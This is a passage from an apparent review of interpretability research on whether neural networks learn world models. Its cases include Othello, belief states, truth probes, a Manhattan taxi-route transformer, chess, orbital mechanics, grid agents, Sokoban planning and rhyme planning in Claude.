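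Representing the board is also different from representing the rules that change it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that trapped nothing and those that were legal only for the other player. They also tested a detector that needed no labels and measured only how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. It scored a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They have not yet edited activations to test whether these signals affect the network's choices.

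The original network mostly follows the rules, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Cao and colleagues contrast it with the championship version. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that this version could make different predictions for the same board when different openings led to it. When they replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network's predictions can therefore depend on the moves that led to a board, even when the board is mostly readable from its activations.

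### Reading probabilities from activations

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a probe has one correct board to recover. A robot that can't tell whether it is in the kitchen or the office needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each room. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next token would contain such probabilities.

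Their training data came from *hidden Markov models*, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. One of these models has three states. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter that matches its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or one of the other two letters, with probability 0.075 each.

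Suppose an observer thinks all three states are equally likely and then sees an A. The probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, the observer first allows for a possible change of state. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to account for the B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
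| After seeing A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible change of state | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Multiplied by the chance of a B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| After seeing B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In matrix form, the new belief is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). Here η is the old belief, T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of moving from each state to every state while emitting token x, and multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾.

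Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the letters, then used linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from its activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal. As a control, they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence. Every prediction then fell at the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

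Some beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, so a good predictor has to distinguish them. The researchers tested this with a process that emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the beliefs read from the activations matched distances between the correct beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to recover these beliefs.

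A transformer can't repeat the calculation in the table for each token in turn, because it processes all the positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that in a one-layer transformer, attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token. For the sequence A, B, this method starts with a probability of one third for state 1, adds 0.44 because of the A and subtracts 0.26 because of the B, which gives 0.51. The same method gives 0.63 for state 2 and −0.14 for state 3. The three values add up to 1, but a probability can't be negative. The MLP that follows attention turns this result into something close to the correct belief. A researcher who probed only the activations between attention and the MLP would see a different fractal and might conclude that the network had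 the wrong beliefs.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same arrangement of beliefs in recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time. But the processes in the original experiments had only three to five hidden states, and realistic ones have far more. Ten independent variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, which is more than the number of dimensions in a typical language model's residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests that a network can avoid this problem by keeping a separate belief about each variable, which would take only 20 numbers in this example.

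### Beliefs in more realistic text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid an eight-valued variable in ordinary English. While a language model wrote the text, Jerpelea edited its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A new transformer trained on this text had to infer the active direction from slight changes in wording. A linear probe of its activations identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text had been made.

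A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving to a neighbour, scored about 52% on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from detecting the effects of each direction, and only a small part from predicting which direction was likely to come next. The original network's advantage over the control disappeared in text before the first switch, as expected if it came from having learned the ring.

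Large language models can also predict the observations a hidden Markov model generates, given a long sequence of them in the prompt, but probably not by a single method. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared twelve language models with several known algorithms, and no algorithm matched the models in every case. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process and reproduced its output weights almost exactly with a fixed formula applied to the last eight observations. Such a network may approximate the right probabilities without updating a belief at every step. In the large models, they found that later layers bypassed some information that a probe could read from earlier ones.

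Large models may also represent beliefs along curves rather than straight lines. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 saw numbers drawn from a bell curve and gradually inferred the curve's mean and spread. The activations for different means and spreads lay on curved surfaces, which linear methods may describe badly.

### Probing for truth

A probe can look for a general difference between true and false statements, rather than for one fact about a room or a board. If a language model's activations marked this difference in the same way for every subject, a researcher could find out what the model takes to be true without asking it. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to detect this difference, using affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France". Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that the classifiers failed on negated sentences such as "Paris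 is not in France", as Friedman and Duede recount in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), the failure remained even when the training data included negated sentences.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't learn the difference between "this sentence is true" and "this city and this country belong together". Adding "not" changes whether the sentence is true, but not whether the city and country belong together. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found a direction for each, a general truth direction and one whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence is negated. Suppose a true affirmative sentence has the value 1 on the general direction and 2 on the other, and a false one has −1 and −2. A probe trained on these sentences might give the two directions weights of 1 and 2.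 A true negated sentence has the values 1 and −2, so its score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, and the probe classifies it as false. If the second direction were weaker, with values of 0.5 and −0.5 and a matching weight of 0.5, the score would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the probe would correctly classify the sentence as true.

This fits what *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found at different depths in a network. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified similar statements almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Testing only on affirmative statements would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers.

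Other papers also replied to Levinstein and Herrmann. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe, though it counts anything better than chance as success. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found that probes generalised better in larger models and when trained on both statements and their opposites. They also tested whether the probes detected only how likely a sentence was as text. A probe trained on likelihood did well on Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth nearly always agree, but did worse than chance where likely sentences tended to be false.

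Garg tested whether the wording of the sentences could explain some of these results. For statements comparing the sizes of numbers, a classifier using only the text was 97% to 99% accurate, so a high probe score on them means little. The transfer tests are more convincing. After both were trained on statements about cities and their negations, the text classifier performed at chance on negated statements about translations, while the probes were 96% to 99% accurate.

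Current evidence therefore suggests that some large models have a truth-related direction that works across subjects and for negated sentences, at least in suitable layers. The evidence is less clear on whether the direction represents truth itself. Friedman and Duede point out that most datasets would have nearly the same labels if they marked what is "widely believed by experts" instead of what is "true". Distinguishing the two would require sentences that experts are wrong about. Researchers also disagree about how much models use the direction, and a representation has to meet further conditions before it counts as a belief.

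### When a network has learned a world model

In 2025 Li and colleagues, three of the team behind Othello-GPT, drew on lessons from probing to propose criteria for when a network has a world model. A simple function must be able to read the world model from the activations but not from the input. They call the world model *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output either. A network trained to rate the mood of reviews has to represent mood to produce its output, so finding mood in its activations would be unsurprising and would not count as emergent.

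A world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. One example comes from a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was positive. Fixing the neuron's value made the network write positive or negative text, depending on the value chosen. A *causally complete* world model would determine the whole output, but this world model was only causal because the neuron did not determine the exact words.

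Othello-GPT meets most of these criteria.

| Criterion | Does Othello-GPT meet it? |
|---|---|
| A simple function reads the board from the activations | Yes, with up to 99.6% accuracy |
| No equally simple function reads it from the input | Yes for whose disc is on a square, but no for whether the square is empty |
| No equally simple function reads it from the output | Probably, because different boards can allow the same moves |
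| The output depends on it | Yes, because edits to the board change the predicted moves |
| It determines the whole output | Probably not, because the network also seems to use simpler rules |

The exception in the second row occurs because a square is empty until someone plays there, so a simple sum over the list of moves is enough to determine whether it is empty. Probes of language models face a similar problem. Counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map of some social and geographical facts, so a probe that finds these facts in a language model may be detecting a pattern that was already in the data.

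The criteria also allow for *local* world models, which work only for some inputs. In one earlier study, a language model adapted to stories about a narrow set of situations tracked what had changed in them, but there was no evidence that it did this for other text. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find only local models in general-purpose systems. If they are right, a probe that correctly reads the robot's room in delivery transcripts may fail when the same language model is writing a story about a robot.

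## A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes, tested from outside and inside

A network may contain an accurate world model and still act as if it had a bad one. This seems to have happened with a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Researchers who studied its outputs in 2024 concluded that it had not learned the street map, but others found the map in its activations in 2026.

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues built routes from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of tokens: the starting intersection, the destination, a series of turns such as N or SW, and a token for the end of the ride. They trained three transformers to predict the next token. One learned from the shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, one from shortest paths with simulated traffic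 delays, and one from 91 million random walks. The training data did not include the map. All three networks nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the random-walk network gave a valid route for 99% of the trips that were not in its training data.

### Compression and distinction

A network's ability to predict legal turns is weak evidence that it has a map. Suppose the robot in the four-room building may only drive through doors. In both the kitchen and the store, its only legal move is east, so a network that did not distinguish the two rooms would still pass any test of its next move. But driving east leads from the kitchen to the hall and from the store to the office, and only the hall has a door to the south, so the sequence "east, south" is legal from the kitchen but not from the store.

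Vafa and colleagues apply this idea to any *finite automaton*, which is a finite list of states with rules for which tokens are legal in each state and which state each legal token leads to. In the taxi data, each state is a pair of current intersection and destination, which gives about 21 million states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if an automaton has no redundant states, every pair of states has a sequence of tokens that distinguishes them, but that sequence may be long. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

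The *compression* test compares two routes that lead to the same state. For the robot, "east" and "east, west, east" both lead from the kitchen to the hall, so the same moves should be legal afterwards. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route and checked whether the network also gave every token in them a probability above 0.01 after the other route. The score is the share of pairs of routes that pass.

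The *distinction* test compares two routes that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of truly distinguishing sequences, like "east, south", that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Among all the sequences the network accepts after only one of the routes, precision is the share that truly distinguish the states.

The random-walk network scored 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall, but only 0.50 for compression. It rarely confused different places, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently. The other networks did badly on both tests. The scores depend on the probability threshold. The random-walk network's compression score was 0.16 with a threshold of 0.1 and rose to 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million, but at that lower threshold its recall fell to 0.11.

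Vafa and colleagues also had the network generate 6,400 routes, and drew a map on which as many of them as possible would be legal. When a turn had no matching street, their program added one. The map was a tangle, with streets leaving intersections in impossible directions or crossing over other streets. To check whether random errors could cause this, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

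Detours also led to invalid routes. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the turns with the legal turn that the network rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. When they chose the legal turns at random, the share fell to 74%. The other two networks completed no routes in either condition. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

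### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They took the taxi's position to be the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90% accurate on new rides for 99.6% of intersections.

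That result alone did not contradict the earlier study, because Vafa and colleagues had already trained a probe that read the current intersection correctly 99% of the time. The new evidence came from editing activations and testing for streets.

In the "teleportation" edit, the taxi is one turn away from its destination. For example, a taxi just north of the destination has to go south, while one at an intersection just west of it would have to go east. At layer 11, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction representing the taxi's real position and added the one representing the other intersection. The edit produced the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without an edit and 8% with randomly chosen intersections. In a larger test, it worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and more than half the time for 94.0%.

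The researchers also tested whether the network encodes where each street leads. They inserted one intersection's direction into otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew the most. The correct next intersection's direction grew the most for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested, and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained eight probes, one for each compass direction, to predict where a turn would lead. On intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, even though the taxi did not take many of these turns.

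The map inside the network is therefore good but perhaps not complete. If a test misses a street, the network may not encode it, or the test may be at fault. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller network during training and found that the score from inserting directions fell while the probes' accuracy rose. So they treat success on the insertion test as good evidence that the network encodes a street, but failure as only weak evidence that it doesn't.

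To reach a destination, the network uses both its map and what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the destination's bearing. They could read the bearing with a median error of 18.1°, and when they set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi drove roughly that way. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, but more than 99% of the moves were still legal.

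### How the taxi loses its place

The network's activations have 1,600 dimensions, and the directions for its 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 of them. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. On average, an intersection's direction is 48° from its nearest neighbour.

Suppose the network encodes the taxi's true position with a strength of 500. The direction for a neighbouring intersection is 48° away, and the cosine of 48° is about 0.67, so that intersection registers at 335 even though the taxi isn't there. Noise in the activations would have to favour the wrong intersection by more than 165 for it to register more strongly than the true one. If the strength of the true position drops to 240, the wrong intersection registers at 161, and the noise only has to favour it by more than 79.

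The signal tends to weaken on rides unlike those in training. The training rides started a median of 9 moves from their destination. The rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map, which Beckmann and colleagues call *stress rides*, started a median of 32 moves away. Some stress rides reached positions where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These positions made up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in stress rides, but they accounted for 57% of the stress rides that left the map.

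Many of the resulting mistakes are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal. It can then often recover, because it computes its position partly from those it encoded earlier in the ride. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* treated a tendency to group states by their legal next moves as a sign that networks were not using the full world model. The taxi network groups intersections this way, but it also has a separate direction for nearly every intersection.

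8.5% of stress rides left the map. The rate of legal turns could still be very high, since a driver who makes one illegal turn in a thousand would make an illegal turn in about 10% of 100-turn rides.

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by weakening the position signal and adding noise during rides that were going well, which led to illegal turns. They then did the reverse, adding the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every turn.

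| | Unedited network | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides with detours that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the illegal stress rides but only about a quarter of the failures on detours. It helps diagnose the problem but is not a practical repair, because someone has to tell the network where the taxi is.

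The low compression score has a similar explanation. In 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, the network encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A good score can also mislead, because two routes can pass the test by leading to the same wrong predictions. Early in its training, one network scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its stress rides stayed on the map.

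### What remains of the criticism

Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a map in terms of a network's outputs. The network must accept exactly the sequences of turns that the map allows, and the random-walk network still fails to do so. If a taxi driver tries to turn where there is no street, the passenger has the same problem whether the driver's map is wrong or the driver is lost. The compression test also detected a real fault, because if two routes to the same place lead to different predictions, the network's behaviour depends on something other than where it is and where it is going.

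The tangled drawing does not show that the network's internal map is tangled. The network could have a correct map but lose track of where the taxi is on it. It could then choose a turn that is illegal at the taxi's real position but legal at the position the network has confused it with. The comparison with randomly changed turns showed that the network wasn't following a correct map with occasional random errors, but it did not test for errors of this kind.

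For the other two networks, the internal analysis mostly agrees with the original verdict.

| Training data | Compression | Rides with detours that succeed | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Streets read by probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.05 | 0.2% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.52 | 63.1% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

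The figures for intersections depend partly on the method. In a separate test on the shortest-path network, a trained probe read the taxi's position correctly 92% of the time. But edits based on that probe produced the intended turn in 21% of cases, and edits based on averages did so in 36%. The network therefore seems to make limited use of the position information.

Knowing why a network fails also helps decide how to improve it. A network with a wrong map needs better information about the streets, while one that gets lost on long rides may just need more practice at them. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained new networks on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. When three-quarters of the turns were replaced at random, an ordinary network completed 85% of its routes, and a network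 also trained to predict its own next internal state completed 95%. Beckmann and colleagues found that the maps inside both networks were about as good as the original network's, but that the ordinary network lost its place only a third as often as the original, and the other only a sixth as often.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used an output test that needs no probability threshold. They call a network *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A single illegal move shows that a network isn't sound, so they looked for ways to force one.

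Researchers trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, using different datasets and training methods. An adversary then played white against each network, starting from 1,000 openings taken from the network's training data. The strongest adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 networks was sound. Against a standard network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An adversary that played random moves did so in 67%, and one that used the method of Vafa and colleagues, playing the move the network rates least likely, did so in 52%. A standard network trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40% of games. But like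 the taxi network, it did worse in unfamiliar situations, failing in 86% of games when each began with 60 random legal moves.

These networks are unsound whatever internal analysis finds, because soundness depends only on outputs and they made illegal moves. But internal analysis could show that a network represented the board correctly and failed to use it. Balogh and Jelasity found signs of this using probes that decoded the board from each network's last layer. They had an adversary choose moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. For the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves that followed were legal on the decoded board. In the other cases, the decoded board was enough to rule out the move.

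Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. They also found almost no relation between the changes to the last layer that would most improve the probe's reading and those that would most improve the predicted move.

The taxi network is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. Edits to its position worked best at layer 11 of 48, and about a quarter of its illegal turns on stress rides came while the correct intersection was still the most active one. A chess network might likewise use a representation of the board in its middle layers, even if the copy in its last layer has no effect. Editing the board in those middle layers would test this more directly.

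### Testing for Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which Vafa also led, tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. After training on 10 million simulated solar systems, the network predicted planets' positions nearly perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

The researchers then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting gravitational force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. Many rules fit so few examples, so the rule a learner settles on reveals what it tends to assume. The network predicted the force poorly at the remaining points, although a simple method that used the planets' true masses, positions and velocities did well.

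They repeated the test with thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the forces the network predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

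An analysis of the released network's internals by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, has so far supported this verdict. It found a problem with how the network received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Every token starts training with a random vector, so at first the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

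Liu and colleagues regard this as enough to explain the failure, because a network can't calculate the distance r without the planets' positions. But the token vectors are only the start of the network's computation. Since the network predicts orbits so accurately, its later layers may well contain better estimates of position.

Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers of their own on simplified orbits, giving them coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training so that the networks would learn to cope with their own errors. What a network learned depended on how many past positions it could see. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force of gravity:

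**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM **r**(t) (Δt)² / |**r**(t)|³.

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt is the time between observations, and GM measures the strength of the sun's gravity. Probes could recover the force from a network given two positions, with an R² of about 0.999. For a network given 100 positions, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but probes could recover the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. This second network seems to predict orbits as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse and following it. Its long predictions were also more accurate than those of the network that calculated forces.

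A network that fits ellipses could fail a test for Newton's law and still have an accurate world model of orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that such a network would do worse in situations unlike its training, but they did not test this. Finding ellipses inside the 2025 network would explain how it predicts orbits so well, but the network would still have failed to apply Newton's law to a new task. Researchers would challenge the verdict more strongly if they found the masses, distances or forces in its activations and showed that strengthening them improves its force predictions. Beckmann and colleagues improved the taxi's driving in much the same way, by strengthening the network's representation of the taxi's position.

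## Using decoded maps and plans to explain an agent's actions

When the robot stops in the office instead of going on to the charger, it may have a mistaken map or it may want to be in the office. Its moves alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a map decoded from its activations might. If the decoded map puts the charger in the office, stopping there made sense given what the robot believed. If the map correctly puts the charger in the store, the map doesn't explain the stop, and the robot may have a different goal or may have planned badly.

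Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model steered an agent to a goal square on grids that measured 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floor to dense mazes. Its prompt showed the whole grid as text, so it never had to remember or guess where the walls were. At each step it reasoned in writing, then chose to go up, down, left or right.

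A move counts as correct if it starts a shortest route to the goal. The model's moves were correct 97.3% of the time on 7-square grids, 78.7% on 15-square grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes.

### Decoding the grid

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Its predictions for all the squares formed a decoded map. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of squares right. Linear probes got only 20% to 39% right, depending on the size of the grid.

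They conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but this comparison can't show that. A linear probe adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates. A new grid changes the first score by the same amount for every square, so the probe ranks the squares in the same order whatever the grid looks like. It can't favour the top left corner as the goal in one grid and the bottom right in another, even if the activations encode the goal's position perfectly. Training a separate linear probe for each square, as researchers did for Othello, would be a fairer test.

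The decoded maps were also imprecise. On 15-square grids, the nonlinear probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct, so it marked about a dozen squares per grid. To get a single position, the researchers took the square with the highest probability. That square was correct about 80% of the time on the smallest grids and about half the time or less on the others, although the average error was under two squares.

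### Which mistakes the map explains

Arghal and colleagues calculated the shortest routes on each decoded map to see whether the model's mistakes made sense given that map. Their *recovery* measure is the share of wrong moves that would have been correct if the decoded map were accurate.

Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the agent, in the same row, with no walls nearby. The only correct move is right, but the agent moves down. If the decoded map shows the goal one row too low, the shortest route on that map can start with either right or down. The agent's move is then wrong on the true grid but correct on the decoded map, so it counts as recovered. If the decoded map had shown the goal one row too high, the move would have been wrong on both.

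| Grids | Moves correct on the true grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 squares a side | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 squares a side | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 squares a side | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls, all sizes | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Densest mazes, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |
| Average over the five sizes | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

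Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. They don't report how high recovery would be by chance, which we need to know to judge this conclusion.

In the example, if a probe put the goal in the wrong row at random, half of its errors would put the goal too low and seem to explain the agent's move, even if they were unrelated to what the model represented. The densest mazes have no loops, so only one move is correct at each step. If a decoded map implied one of the other three moves at random, it would match the agent's wrong move a third of the time. In a corridor, the only alternative to going forward is going back, so any map that implied the wrong direction would match the agent's wrong move.

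The 37.4% for the densest mazes may therefore be no better than luck. The 74.2% for 11-square grids is harder to explain as luck, but the chance level depends on how often the best move on the decoded map differs from the best move on the true grid. Researchers could estimate that level by applying the probe's errors from one grid to another and counting how many wrong moves they appear to explain.

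The model's moves also fit the true grid slightly better than the decoded map, at 86.9% against 82.5%. If the decoded map exactly matched the model's beliefs, and the model acted on them, we would expect its moves to fit the decoded map better. Among moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were correct on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. Many of the errors in the decoded maps must therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

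Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the agent's moves better than the true grid did. But every extra candidate gives a move another way to count as correct, so adding candidates would improve the fit even if they were random.

The evidence is also correlational. The researchers tried to change the model's moves by *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on a different input, in this case a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while patching all the layers together always did. The second result is little evidence that the model uses the decoded map, because replacing every layer's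 activations for the grid text is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The model can also look back at the grid text at any point, so it may not need the summary that the probe reads.

Some mistakes may not come from errors in the map. In another experiment, the researchers put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in games, so the researchers suspect that an association from training competed with the goal in the prompt. This could happen even if the model's map had the goal in exactly the right place.

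### Before and after reasoning

The researchers decoded the maps from the model's activations before it reasoned, but the model chose its move afterwards. By the end of the reasoning, the decoded map's accuracy had fallen from 75% to 60%. A separate decoder, trained to predict the next ten moves at once, became more accurate on the next move, rising from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

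The activations from after reasoning were better for predicting up to four moves. Those from before reasoning were better for longer sequences, though the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the general layout towards the immediate choice. The probes read only a few tokens and the grid is still in the prompt, so this doesn't show that the model has lost access to the layout. The shift does make the recovery measure harder to interpret, because a model might start with an imprecise map, correct it by rereading the grid as it reasons, and then make a mistake for some other reason.

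### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Researchers working with smaller networks have gone further by editing a decoded plan and watching the agent follow the new one. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must get boxes onto targets and can push the boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a model-free agent, which had learned the game from reward alone.

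The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When they made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate, as expected if the network was still refining it.

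The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. For squares on the short route, they added the probe's "never" vector to the activations. For the start of the long route, they added the probe's vector for the direction of travel. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made edits with random vectors of similar size.

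| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random edits | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the other one. The real edits still had a large effect, especially in the third layer.

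A plan describes what the agent will do, which is different from a model of what its actions cause. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), identified part of such a model in the weights of a similar network. They could read the plan without a probe because the network has sets of activations, which they call *path channels*, with one number for each square of the board. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

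The network's weights extend these plans one square at a time. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, the weights raise the "right" activation on the next square, where the box will be after the push. The weights therefore encode where a push moves the box, which is part of a transition function. The network also extends plans backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and remove it from the plan.

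Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by trying to make the agent choose a different next move. Editing the channels for boxes and for the agent together worked in 88.1% of cases. Edits based on probes worked in 82.5% of cases for box movements and only 20.7% for the agent's own movements. They attribute the lower rates to the probes also relying on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not cause the moves. A probe can therefore predict an agent's actions well and still be a poor guide to what to edit. This might partly explain why the single-layer edits failed in GPT-OSS-20B, although those edits did not use the probe's directions.

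### Planning a rhyme

Language models can also prepare for a word well before they write it. In 2025, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers used a more interpretable approximation of the network to find *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line.

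The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", though the line no longer rhymed. The edits changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, so the model was using the planned word to construct the line.

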